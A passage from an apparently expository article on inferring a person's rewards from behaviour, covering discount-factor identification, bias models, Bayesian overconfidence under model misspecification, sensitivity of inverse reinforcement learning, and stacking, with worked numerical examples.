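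With two people in the simplest of these tasks, exactly one reward fitted for every combination Yao and colleagues tried. About 40% of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks. They leave open when, in general, the behaviour of several people determines both the reward and the discount factors. They also assume exact knowledge of each person's policy, which nobody has for real people.

### Changing only the future

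Economists often look for two situations that give the same immediate reward but lead to different futures. If a person behaves differently in them, she must care about the future. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, call the assumption of equal immediate rewards an exclusion restriction, because it excludes whatever differs between the situations from affecting the immediate reward.

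One example comes from a study of drug insurance for older Americans. The people insured paid 25% of the cost of their drugs until total spending for the year reached $2,510, then paid the full cost up to $5,726. Someone who considers only today's price would cut back after reaching the $2,510 threshold, whereas someone who looks ahead would start cutting back before it. Telling these two apart this way assumes that a prescription is worth the same to patients whether they are just below the threshold or far below it. This would be false if people near the threshold tended to be sicker.

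In some problems, such as deciding when to stop doing something, this is enough to determine the discount factor, which equals the change in the log odds of the choice divided by the change in the expected value of the future. In most problems, though, the value of the future itself depends on the discount factor. A person who cares little about a large change can respond the same way as one who cares a lot about a small change. Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions in which the same choices fit discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95.

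An exclusion restriction generally leaves a set of separate values for the discount factor, with only finitely many outside the region close to one. A second restriction can rule out some of these. If no discount factor fits, a restriction or some other part of the model must be wrong. Without any such restriction, every discount factor fits, so the data could never show that the model is wrong.

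### Options of known value

In Abbring and Daljord's model, once the discount factor is known, the rewards are unique if we assume that the observer knows the value of one option in every state. If she actually knows this value, for example because the option pays a fixed sum of money, the ambiguity from shaping disappears.

In the running example, S is known to be worth 4, but it arrives immediately and L doesn't, so comparing them mixes the value of L with the effect of the delay. A better reference is a delayed S, delivered three steps from now.

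The delayed S allows two separate measurements. Offered S now or S later, the hyperbolic discounter takes S now with probability 0.82, and someone who doesn't discount takes it half the time. This choice measures discounting without involving L. L and the delayed S have the same delay, so discounting can't reverse their order. Offered these two, the hyperbolic discounter with reward A picks L with probability 0.68, and the Boltzmann chooser with reward B picks it with probability 0.32. About eleven such choices give odds of twenty to one between these two models, which is less than half the number the delay test needs.

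The delayed S has to be worth as much as S now, apart from any discounting. A hot lunch that arrives cold would not be a fair reference. The comparison also cannot detect any bias that affects only L. The person who doubts that L will arrive picks it with probability 0.32, just like someone who doesn't want it, so the observer still needs the proof that L arrives.

### Tasks where the reward is known

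An observer who knows what a person is trying to achieve can treat the difference between the person's behaviour and the best possible behaviour as bias. Games are convenient for this because the reward is known. In chess, for example, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

In tennis, the server wants to win the point. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Anderson and colleagues, which concluded that many elite players could win significantly more often by changing their strategy for choosing serve direction. An earlier study, which looked at one point at a time, had found professionals' choices broadly consistent with the best strategy. So even when the reward is known, the measured bias depends on how the researcher sets up the problem.

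Sandholtz and colleagues ran an experiment on where in the service box to aim. A serve near the lines is harder to return but more likely to go out, so the best target depends on the player's accuracy. Match records don't show where a player was aiming, so a serve that lands well inside the line could have been aimed there or could have badly missed a target closer to the line. The researchers asked eight members of a university team to mark the targets they thought best, then recorded 567 serves. They calculated each player's best targets for first and second serves from the scatter of that player's serves and a separate model of how the landing spot affects the outcome of the point.

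In 44 of 64 combinations of player, first or second serve, and target area, the players centred their serves closer to the lines than the estimated best target. This is a small bias towards risk if the players cared only about winning points, but part of it is a preference if some also enjoyed hitting serves that nobody can reach. The "known" reward in a study like this is therefore an assumption, though a fairly safe one in a competitive sport.

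An observer doesn't always need to know the whole reward. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a study that used the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad to estimate how skilled drivers were. Their own method, which learns from behaviour labelled with the true rewards, needs much more. On a task in which a simulated robot arm had to move an object, it scored 0.78 out of 1 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. When the labels didn't cover the places the robot later explored, the method sometimes inferred rewards with false peaks, which the robot then pursued.

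Labels can even resolve the ambiguity between a reward and its opposite. In another of Schwarzer and colleagues' tests, simulated demonstrators reached for a point at a fixed offset from the goal. In the extreme case, this point was the goal's mirror image. The method learned this relationship and inferred rewards that led to nearly optimal behaviour. It handled consistent errors like these better than random ones, because a consistent error can be undone.

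### Does the bias carry over?

A bias measured on one task helps with another only if the person has the same bias in both. Schwarzer and colleagues' optimality theorem explicitly assumes this by requiring behaviour in training and in use to come from the same distribution.

The observer who gave hyperbolic discounting a prior probability of 0.2 ended up with a probability of 0.20 for reward A after 100 choices. Suppose she now learns that the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 when playing a game for points. If she is certain that this carries over, the probability of reward A rises to nearly 1. If she thinks there is an even chance that it carries over, and otherwise keeps her old prior, the probability rises to 0.60. If she thinks the game is irrelevant, it stays at 0.20.

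Researchers can test this assumption by measuring the bias on at least two tasks with known rewards and checking whether the estimate from one predicts choices in another. The tasks should differ in the ways that matter for the intended use, so two games played for points wouldn't be enough. Researchers can also check more directly by offering the person S now or S later in the setting where the system will be used. About a dozen choices would usually show whether k is closer to 1 or 0 there.

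### Statements, regret and corrections

People also say what they want, and they sometimes regret what they did. To use this evidence, the observer needs an assumption about what people's rewards are likely to be, or about what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and observation alone can't supply it.

Suppose someone chooses S and later says that she wishes she had chosen L. An observer might assume that a person who values L more would say this with probability 0.7, and a person who values S more would say it with probability 0.2. If the two rewards were equally likely beforehand, the statement raises the probability that she values L more to 0.78. But this result depends on the two assumed probabilities. If most people say they should have waited because it sounds responsible, the probabilities could be almost equal, and the statement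 would be very weak evidence. Hearing it ten times wouldn't help much either, since a person who says it for appearances will keep saying it.

Regret also depends on the bias. The person who wrongly believes that L rarely arrives has no reason to regret choosing S until she learns the truth. Her lack of regret before then is therefore weak evidence that she values S more than L.

One objection to relying on reports is that they are also behaviour, with their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann reject simply using a person's own assessment of her rationality, citing evidence that the order of questions affects the values people report and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

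In the tennis experiment, for example, the players' stated targets were closer to the lines than the centres of their serves were in 57 of the 64 combinations, and the serves were much closer to the estimated best targets. All the players said they would aim at the same spots on first and second serves, yet the gap between stated targets and actual serves was largest on second serves, where a miss loses the point. A coach who changed their serves to match their stated targets would probably have made the serves worse. Some players heard others choose their targets, which may have influenced what they said.

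Combining reports with choices can still help when their errors have different causes. Temptation affects what a person does in front of a donut shop more than what she says the day before, while wanting to look sensible probably affects her report more than her choice. If the two disagree, the observer has to decide which error is more likely, which again requires a normative assumption.

Knowing how a person reached a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann write the poker player's two possible ways of deciding as programs. One calls the bet if her estimated chance of winning is above one half, and the other calls if it is below. Anyone who could read her program would know whether she wanted to win, provided that the quantity labelled as the chance of winning really represented it. For a human player, one would have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

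Corrections are more useful when the system explains what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup.

In their model, each feature influences her demonstrations by its importance to her multiplied by the attention she pays to it. An importance of 5 with an attention of 0.1 has the same effect as an importance of 0.5 with full attention. The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if she were controlling them, and uses a language model to judge which are likely to matter. It tells her which features it is unsure about and asks her to demonstrate the task again with those in mind.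 If she now gives the laptop her full attention, its effect would be 5 under the first explanation and 0.5 under the second.

In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues found that these targeted requests recovered rewards significantly better than random requests or more demonstrations. They assume that naming a feature changes only how much attention a person pays to it. But someone who hears a robot mention the laptop may conclude that she is supposed to care about it.

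### Choosing the next question

If questions take up people's time, a system should ask the ones that are likely to teach it the most about the reward. The standard measure is expected information gain. For a question q with possible answers y, it is

gain(q) = H(R) − Σᵧ P(y|q) × H(R|y)

H(R) is the entropy of the reward, which measures the observer's current uncertainty about it, and H(R|y) is the uncertainty that would remain after answer y. The observer doesn't know which answer will come, so she averages over the possible answers. In joint inference, she computes P(y|q) by averaging over all combinations of reward and bias model, weighted by their current probabilities.

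The table gives the expected information, in bits, from a single choice, assuming that the three people who choose S with probability 0.68 are equally likely and that L can't arrive sooner than one step from now. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Question | About the reward | About the bias |
|---|---|---|
| S or L, both ten steps later | 0.01 | 0.03 |
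| S now or S in three steps | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| S or L, with proof that L arrives | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| S or L in one step, with proof that L arrives | 0.15 | 0.24 |

An observer who wanted to identify the bias would offer the proof alone. Much of the evidence she gained would help her distinguish discounting from a false belief, both of which come with reward A. If she also moved L closer, she would learn less about the bias but more than twice as much about the reward, because both people with reward A would become less likely to choose S.

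An observer who asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict may learn nothing, since a choice between two identical copies of S is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this fault in an earlier method for choosing where a person should start a demonstration. One of their grids has a "jail" square that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so the person's actions remain unpredictable, and the earlier method can keep asking for demonstrations from that square forever.

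Bajgar and colleagues instead choose the starting point with the highest expected information gain about the reward. Their method assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with a known noise level, so it doesn't have to balance learning about the reward against learning about the bias. The same formula works for a library, but it needs more computation because each possible answer to each possible question requires a new joint posterior.

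They also propose a second measure, for a system that only needs to act well. It measures information about how much reward the system's current policy would lose in each state, and the aim is to keep the overall loss below a chosen limit with high probability. If such a system only has to decide whether to give a person L or S, and it knows she values L more, it has no reason to ask whether L is worth 10 or 20.

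## When the true model of the person is not in the library

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that one of the models in the library produced the person's choices. If none of them did, Bayes' rule still gives the models probabilities that add up to one. A plainly wrong model can get a probability close to one, and we would then be almost certain of its reward too.

### Three cases

Statisticians distinguish three ways in which a list of models can relate to the truth, which Yao and colleagues set out in their work on stacking:

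- In the M-closed case, one of the models on the list generated the data, though nobody knows which.
- In the M-complete case, someone could write down the true model, but the list leaves it out, for example because it is too slow to compute with or too hard to explain.
- In the M-open case, the true model isn't on the list and nobody can write it down, because they lack the time, the knowledge or the computing power.

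An experiment with simulated people is M-closed whenever the library includes the rule that the experimenter programmed. A designer would be in the M-complete case if they trusted a detailed model of the brain but used five simple bias models because the detailed one took an hour to run for each choice.

Real people almost certainly belong to the M-open case. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science, psychology and decision science. They conclude that no model of people will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Studies of individual biases support this conclusion. People plan further ahead when a puzzle requires it, and their loss aversion can reverse when the range of gambles changes. A designer can add models for these effects, but has no reason to think the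 library would then be complete.

Bayesian model averaging is the right method for the M-closed case because it assumes that one of the models on the list generated the data. It assigns no probability to the possibility that none of them did.

### Where the weight goes

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a model's predictions are from the truth. If the person takes each action x with probability p(x) and the model predicts q(x), it is

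D = Σₓ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

D is zero if the predictions are exactly right and positive otherwise. It is also the amount of log-likelihood that the model loses per choice, on average, compared with the truth. For two models with no free parameters and equal prior probabilities, the expected log odds in favour of model 2 after n choices are therefore

n × (D₁ − D₂)

As n grows, all the weight goes to the model with the smaller divergence, however bad its predictions are. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a very general version of this, in which the posterior concentrates around whichever of the allowed distributions have the smallest divergence from the truth. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that when the model is wrong, several parameter values can remain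 candidates, and the posterior need not settle among them.

The reward doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose a person has reward A, so she values L at 10 and S at 4, and she doesn't discount. But on 58% of occasions she takes S out of habit, without considering L. The rest of the time she chooses by the Boltzmann formula. She then chooses S with probability

0.58 + 0.42 × 0.047 ≈ 0.60

The library contains two fixed explanations, neither of which includes habit. One is a hyperbolic discounter with reward A and k = 0.5, to whom L seems worth 4, so the predicted rate of choosing S is 0.50. The other is a Boltzmann chooser with reward B, for whom the predicted rate is 0.68.

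The divergences are 0.0201 for the discounting model and 0.0142 for the Boltzmann model. After 1,000 choices, the expected log odds are 6.0 in favour of the Boltzmann model, or about 400 to one. An observer would wrongly conclude that the person values S more. The discounting model has the right reward, but it fits the choices less well because its predicted rate is slightly further from 0.60.

If the person instead had reward B but chose at random 44% of the time because she wasn't paying attention, her rate would also be 0.60. The Boltzmann model would still win by the same margin, but this time its reward would be right. Whether the nearest model has the right reward depends on what is missing from the library, and the weights contain no information about that.

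### Confident, and different each time

The 400 to one figure is an expectation, and a single dataset can be far from it. The standard deviation of the log odds after 1,000 choices is 11.7, nearly twice the expected value. About three datasets in ten favour the discounting model, often strongly. In one dataset in ten, the person chooses S 580 times or fewer, which makes the odds for the discounting model about 9,000 to one or higher.

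| Choices seen | Discounting model above 0.99 | Boltzmann model above 0.99 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 13% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 93% | 3% |

Increasing the number of choices from 100 to 1,000 nearly doubles the chance that the method becomes almost certain of the model that predicts worse. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) write that such a method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable".

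The simplest example is a fair coin and two wrong models, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and the other with 0.6. With enough tosses, one model usually gets nearly all the probability, even though the two are equally wrong and an even split might seem more reasonable. After 1,000 tosses, only 27% of datasets leave the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, and after a million tosses fewer than 1% do. In the limit, half of all datasets give complete certainty for one model and half for the other.

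If the first model's chance of heads is 0.42 instead, that model is closer to the truth, and its probability approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows. But with 1,000 tosses, the worse model still gets a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of this is above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

These reversals arise when the models err in opposite directions. Yang and Zhu find that when the models' chances are 0.4 and 0.42, both too low, the better model wins without reversals. In the running example, the predicted rates of 0.50 and 0.68 lie on either side of the true rate. If the library's rates had been 0.68 and 0.84, both too high, inference would have settled on the 0.68 model within about 100 choices, although that model would still have been wrong about the person.

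Yang and Zhu studied the problem because biologists who use Bayesian methods to infer the family trees of species often get probabilities near 100%, sometimes for trees that contradict each other. They simulated DNA sequences from a known tree, then analysed them with a slightly wrong model of how DNA changes. With 10,000 sites per sequence, the analysis gave a wrong tree a probability above 99% in 16.6% of datasets.

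One defence of Bayes' rule is that the user caused the error by leaving the true model off the list, and adding a fair coin to the list does solve the coin problem. Yang and Zhu take this defence seriously, but reply that a good method of inference shouldn't be so sensitive to the assumed model. The defence is even weaker for human behaviour, because in the M-open case nobody knows which model to add.

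Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, worked out what makes the odds vary so much from dataset to dataset. For two linear regression models that assume the same noise variance σ², when the true noise variance is σ*², they proved that the variance of the log odds is

(σ*²/σ²) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + ½ × (σ*²/σ²)² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are each model's closest approximation to the true averages, and ‖H₁ − H₂‖² measures the flexibility that the two models don't share. The odds are therefore unstable if these approximations differ greatly, if the models are flexible in different ways, or if the data vary more than the models allow.

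All three problems can affect a library of biases, which usually contains a few sharply different models, each with its own parameters. Yang and Zhu's results and the running example show that the first problem can occur even when the models have no free parameters. The standard deviation of 11.7 is the gap between the two models' log odds of choosing S (0.75) multiplied by the standard deviation of the number of S choices (15.5).

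The third problem, which is easy to overlook with people, is that the models treat each choice as an independent draw. Suppose the person instead makes one decision and repeats it for four lunches in a row. Her overall rate is still 0.60, but the 1,000 choices now contain only 250 decisions, and the standard deviation of the log odds doubles. In about 85% of datasets, one of the models then gets a probability above 0.99, and in about a third of all datasets that model is the discounting model.

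To see whether published results have this problem, Oelrich and colleagues used the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original one to imitate collecting the data again. They reanalysed a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy, in which one version had received a probability of 0.99. In 35% of 1,000 resampled datasets, some version received more than 0.99, but which version did so varied among five. They found similar instability in a brain-imaging study of 25 people, whose original results had indicated with certainty where sound enters a network of three regions.

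An observer of the habitual person could discover that something is wrong without resampling, by checking each model against the data separately, as Yang and Zhu note that biologists already do. The Boltzmann model predicts about 680 choices of S in 1,000, give or take 15, so a count of 600 would be very unlikely. The discounting model predicts about 500, give or take 16, and fails just as badly. The odds between the models don't show this because they only compare the models with each other. Separate checks would show that both models are wrong, but not what is missing.

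Stacking and other fixes change how the candidate models are weighted when the library doesn't contain the true one. But they aim to improve predictions, while the observer wants to infer the person's reward.

### Good predictions, wrong reward

Making the library more flexible after a failed check can make the check pass while leaving the inferred preferences wrong. Suppose the designer lets L have any value. Boltzmann rationality then fits the habitual person's choices exactly when L is 3.2. The check now passes, and no further choices of the same kind could count against the model. But the person values L at 10, and under the model she still prefers S.

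The reward is a latent variable, meaning a quantity in the model that nobody observes directly. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate latent variables. Fitting a correct model to enough data generally recovers the latent variables, but if the model is wrong, the fitting procedure adjusts them to compensate for whatever the model left out. A variable labeled "utility" may therefore not match what the person values.

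In Steinhardt's example, a shop infers customers' tastes from the drinks they buy. Customers like cold drinks on warm days, but the shop has no record of the weather. The shop's model may attribute the pattern to something that happens to vary with temperature, become less certain about everyone's tastes, or move the values of the drinks closer together so that random noise can explain the switching. The habitual person's inferred value of 3.2 is an error of the last kind, because the model can't represent her habit and moves L close to S instead.

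More data of the same kind don't help when the true model is missing from the library. Steinhardt compares the problem to fitting a straight line to a curve. With plenty of points, we can find the best line precisely, but the best line differs from one stretch of the curve to another. In the same way, the best-fitting reward in a wrong model depends on which situations the observer saw.

Steinhardt suggests judging a hidden quantity by whether it predicts well in many different situations, including ones that haven't occurred. The fitted Boltzmann model would fail this test. If the value of L rose by 6, the model would predict that the person's rate of choosing S drops to 0.07, but the true rate would stay at 0.58.

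Tests designed for one library can mislead, though, when the true model is not in it. Making L arrive immediately was the quickest way to separate a discounter with reward A from a Boltzmann chooser with reward B. A habitual person doesn't respond to the change, so she keeps choosing S 60% of the time. The discounting model predicts 5% and the Boltzmann model 68%. On average, four such choices wrongly favour reward B by about 100 to one.

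The missing process can also be outside the person's mind. If L were sold out 58% of the time and the observer didn't know, the choices would look the same. Skalse and Abate, citing work by Freedman and colleagues, report that this kind of error, where the observer is wrong about which options the person had, can be catastrophic.

### How much error the reward inherits

If every model of people is somewhat wrong, the method is useful only if a small error in the model causes a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging. Both concern the single reward that best fits the data and assume that the correct model would give a unique answer.

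The discouraging theorem applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any dataset and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the assumed model, for every reward and in every state. Yet the squared error in this person's inferred reward is more than half the largest that the range of rewards allows. The result does not depend on unlucky data, since every action in the dataset is the one that this person was most likely to take.

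The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the observer sees a single action, a number between 0 and 1. For nearly all rewards, the person behaves as the observer's model assumes. For a small set of rewards, however, actions in a tiny interval around the observed one are a billion times more likely than the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, the person's actual policy and the modelled one are almost identical overall. The observed action is overwhelming evidence for that small set of rewards, but the observer, relying on the model, treats it as ordinary.

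No real person's errors would line up with a dataset in this way, and Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial. Their encouraging theorem excludes it by requiring strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If both the person and the assumed model meet this condition, then

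average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence is Kullback-Leibler, taken between the person's policy and the assumed policy and averaged over the states she visits. A more accurate model of the person therefore gives a stronger guarantee about the reward.

How useful the guarantee is depends on c. Suppose L can be worth anything from 0 to 10, its true value is 10, and the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality. If the person discounts very slightly, with k = 0.05, the theorem limits the squared error to 2.5, and the actual squared error is 1.7. If k is 1, the actual squared error is 56 and the limit is about 1,800, which is uninformative because the squared error can't exceed 100 in this range anyway.

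Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two biases, false beliefs and short-sightedness. For false beliefs, the bound is the error in the believed probabilities multiplied by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 400. An error of 0.01 in the beliefs could mean a divergence of up to 4, which is more than the divergence between choosing S 68% of the time and 5% of the time. These results show that the error disappears as the model approaches the truth, but they don't rule out a large error for a model we are likely to have.

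The condition also fails more easily than the chocolate example suggests. It fails for the habitual person because her chance of choosing S levels off at 0.58 as L becomes more valuable, so the curve flattens and bends the wrong way. It fails for the two-step planner because the value of L has no effect on her choices. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it also fails, and warn that relying on the bound without checking the condition could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

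Their experiments produced smaller errors than the worst cases. In three small grids, a simulated person could walk to a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer square worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others discounted future rewards too heavily. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the assumed model and the simulated person. The same was true in the Lunar Lander game for simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly.

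Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate the group, and used assumed models ranging from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation. Assumed models closer to the imitation gave more accurate estimates of the landing pad's position.

This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The unknown reward was a single number, and the improved models were mixtures that contained more and more of the right answer. A psychologist who adds one bias to a model and omits another may not get steadily closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues' simulations give the result some independent support, since bias models with the wrong parameters still did much better than assuming noise alone.

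### Which mistakes are harmless

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Hong and colleagues measure the ordinary distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing which policy is best, while reversing the sign of every reward produces only a small distance if the rewards are all very small, even though it turns the best policy into the worst.

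Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between rewards that is unaffected by shaping and overall scale. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it can't exceed one.

Suppose a person chooses S 49% of the time, but the observer's model is off by two percentage points, so the fitted reward corresponds to 51%. The person values L more than S by 0.08, and the observer infers the reverse. This error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure but as large as possible by a measure that ignores scale. If the person is almost indifferent, the first measure seems right, because she loses only 0.08 when given S. But her choices may be near 50% because she is careless about something that matters to her, and then she could lose much more from the same mistake.

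An earlier paper gives an exact condition for a mistake to be harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write f for the assumed model and g for the way the person really turns rewards into behaviour. They assume unlimited data and a learner that finds a reward with a perfect fit. If f itself leaves no harmful ambiguity, then wrongly using f is harmless exactly when

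g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

where t changes rewards only in ways that don't matter. The person must behave just as the assumed model would with an equivalent reward.

They prove that if "equivalent" means ranking all policies in the same order, t can only multiply rewards by a positive number, apart from shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes, which never affect a Boltzmann chooser's behaviour. Multiplying the rewards has the same effect as changing β, so the only harmless mistake for an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is to get the noise level wrong. The true β can even differ from one reward function to another, as long as it is the same in every state. With limited data, a wrong β does matter, as Ghosal and colleagues showed for guesses that were too high.

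By this standard, overlooking any systematic bias is harmful for at least some rewards, but it may be harmless for the plausible ones. An observer who overlooks discounting with k = 0.5 infers that L is worth two-fifths of its real value. The observer ranks the options correctly if L is really worth more than 10 or less than 4, and wrongly if it is worth between 4 and 10.

The 2024 paper allows for this by letting the designer restrict the set of possible rewards and choose a tolerance, ε. Skalse and Abate then call a model robust if it meets four conditions:

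1. Whenever the assumed model with one reward matches the person's behaviour with another, the two rewards are within ε of each other.
2. Whenever two rewards give the same behaviour under the assumed model, they are also within ε of each other.
3. The assumed model can produce every behaviour that the person can.
4. The assumed model and the person really do differ.

The theory depends mostly on the first condition. Under the third, it covers wrong models only if they fit perfectly, as Boltzmann rationality with an adjustable L does, so it excludes the two fixed models that predicted 0.50 and 0.68. For a finite library, a designer could test the first condition against specific rivals by simulating people with habits, moods or missing options and comparing the inferred rewards with the true ones, though passing would show robustness only to those rivals.

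### People who are still learning

Every model in the library represents a person as following one fixed policy. But someone using a film recommender may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers. Her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes because she doesn't know them yet.

Suppose a person with reward A has never tried L and expects it to be worth 2.5. For her first 50 choices, she picks S with probability 0.68. Then she learns what L is like, and for the next 50 she picks S with probability 0.05. Over all 100 choices, she will typically pick S about 36 times. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with a fixed reward would favour reward B by more than 200 billion to one, although her recent choices clearly show that she prefers L. About 29 more choices would bring the odds back to even.

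Adding hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 to the library wouldn't fix this. A discounter with reward A predicts the same 0.68 as a Boltzmann chooser with reward B, so the observer would split the weight between these two models, even though she has neither that bias nor reward B. The order of her choices contains the information needed to correct this, but models with fixed policies ignore order.

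In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can recover in such cases without knowing exactly how the person learns. The learner sees her own rewards, but the observer sees only her actions. They consider two broad kinds of learner.

The first is a no-regret learner, whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can find a good action by assuming that the learner's most recent action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does.

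But the observer can't recover the rest of her preferences. Someone who always takes the same action has no regret if that action is the only good one or if all the actions are equally good. Any estimate must be wrong in at least one of these cases, and watching for longer doesn't help. So an assistant would know what to give her, but not what to offer if that ran out.

The second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using reward estimates that become accurate over time. Because she sometimes takes inferior actions, the observer can learn how much she values them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse a simple method that estimates each action's reward, up to a constant, as 1/β times the logarithm of its share of her choices so far.

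If her total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, and the shares of the rarest actions don't become too small, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. Early choices stay in the count, but later ones gradually outnumber them. The method needs a known β and can't start until she has tried every action.

Both results assume that the person eventually learns to choose the option she likes best. Someone who tries L once, happens to get a bad one and never orders it again isn't a no-regret learner, and her last choice is a poor guide to what she would like. A designer could add a model of people who give up too soon, but would have to specify how soon, and the library would still be incomplete if anyone learned in some other way.

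## Methods for weighting models that are all wrong

Statisticians have developed several ways to combine models when none of them is right. Most are designed to improve predictions, so they may or may not help with inferring rewards. A good test case is the habitual person, who has reward A and chooses S 60% of the time. The library contains only a discounting model with reward A, which predicts 50%, and a Boltzmann model with reward B, which predicts 68%. After 600 choices of S in 1,000, Bayes' rule favours the wrong reward by about 400 to one.

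### Stacking

Stacking drops the assumption that a single model produced all the data. It looks for the mixture of the models' predictions that best predicts choices the models haven't seen. Yao and colleagues choose the weights w to maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₘ wₘ × P(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, m)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. Here yᵢ is the i-th choice and y₋ᵢ is all the others, so each model learns from every choice except one and then predicts the one left out. Otherwise a flexible model would get credit for fitting the noise in choices it had already seen.

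The formula omits both the bias prior and the marginal likelihood, so a very wide range for k counts less heavily against hyperbolic discounting than it does under Bayes' rule.

The two models of the habitual person have no adjustable parameters, so leaving out a choice doesn't change their predictions. Stacking gives the discounting model a weight of 0.44 and the Boltzmann model 0.56, because

0.44 × 0.50 + 0.56 × 0.68 ≈ 0.60

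which is exactly her rate. The weights vary from one set of 1,000 choices to another, but only by about 0.09 either way.

Refitting every model once for each choice would be slow. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and draw parameter values from its posterior. They then divide each draw's weight by the probability of the left-out choice under that draw, which cancels that choice's influence. A few draws can get very large weights, so they smooth the largest 20% of the weights and refit the model without that choice wherever the smoothing looks unreliable. For reward inference, the reweighting needs no new planning, since the system has already computed the probability of each choice under each reward it sampled.

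### What a stacking weight means

Reichelt and colleagues explain that a stacking weight estimates the chance that the next data point comes from a given model, whereas a posterior probability concerns which model produced all the data. The weight of 0.44 therefore does not mean that reward A has a 44% probability of being right. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, prove that stacking weights minimise expected prediction loss in large samples when a true model exists but is inaccessible. They argue that when nobody can conceive of a true model, the weights only label possible actions, such as which prediction to make.

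The inattentive person with reward B, who chooses at random 44% of the time, also has a rate of 0.60. Stacking gives the discounting model a weight of 0.44 for her too, because that model happens to predict a coin toss. The weights describe her behaviour perfectly, but she has reward B at every choice, while the habitual person, who gets the same weights, always has reward A.

The weights often aren't unique. Suppose we stack every combination of reward and bias in the original five-model library separately. A mixture predicts S with probability 0.60 if it gives a weight of 0.13 to the Boltzmann chooser with reward A and 0.87 to models that predict S with probability 0.68. The 0.87 could go to the Boltzmann chooser with reward B, to the hyperbolic discounter with reward A, or to both in any proportion, so the total weight on reward A could be anything from 0.13 to 1. Adding copies of a model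 leaves the stacked prediction unchanged, which Yao and colleagues rightly count as an advantage for prediction.

The mixture's perfect fit in one situation also doesn't carry over to the next. If L became worth 6 more, the mixture of two models would predict that the habitual person chooses S 16% of the time, but she would still choose it 58% of the time.

### How well stacking predicts

Yao and colleagues tested stacking on data from a bell curve centred on 3.4, with eight candidate curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging converged on the curve centred on 3. Stacking combined several curves and predicted better except in very small samples. In a regression with 15 relevant predictors, where each model could use only one, stacking did best of seven methods. It even beat Bayesian averaging when the candidates included the right model, because Bayesian averaging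 was highly sensitive to the priors on the parameters.

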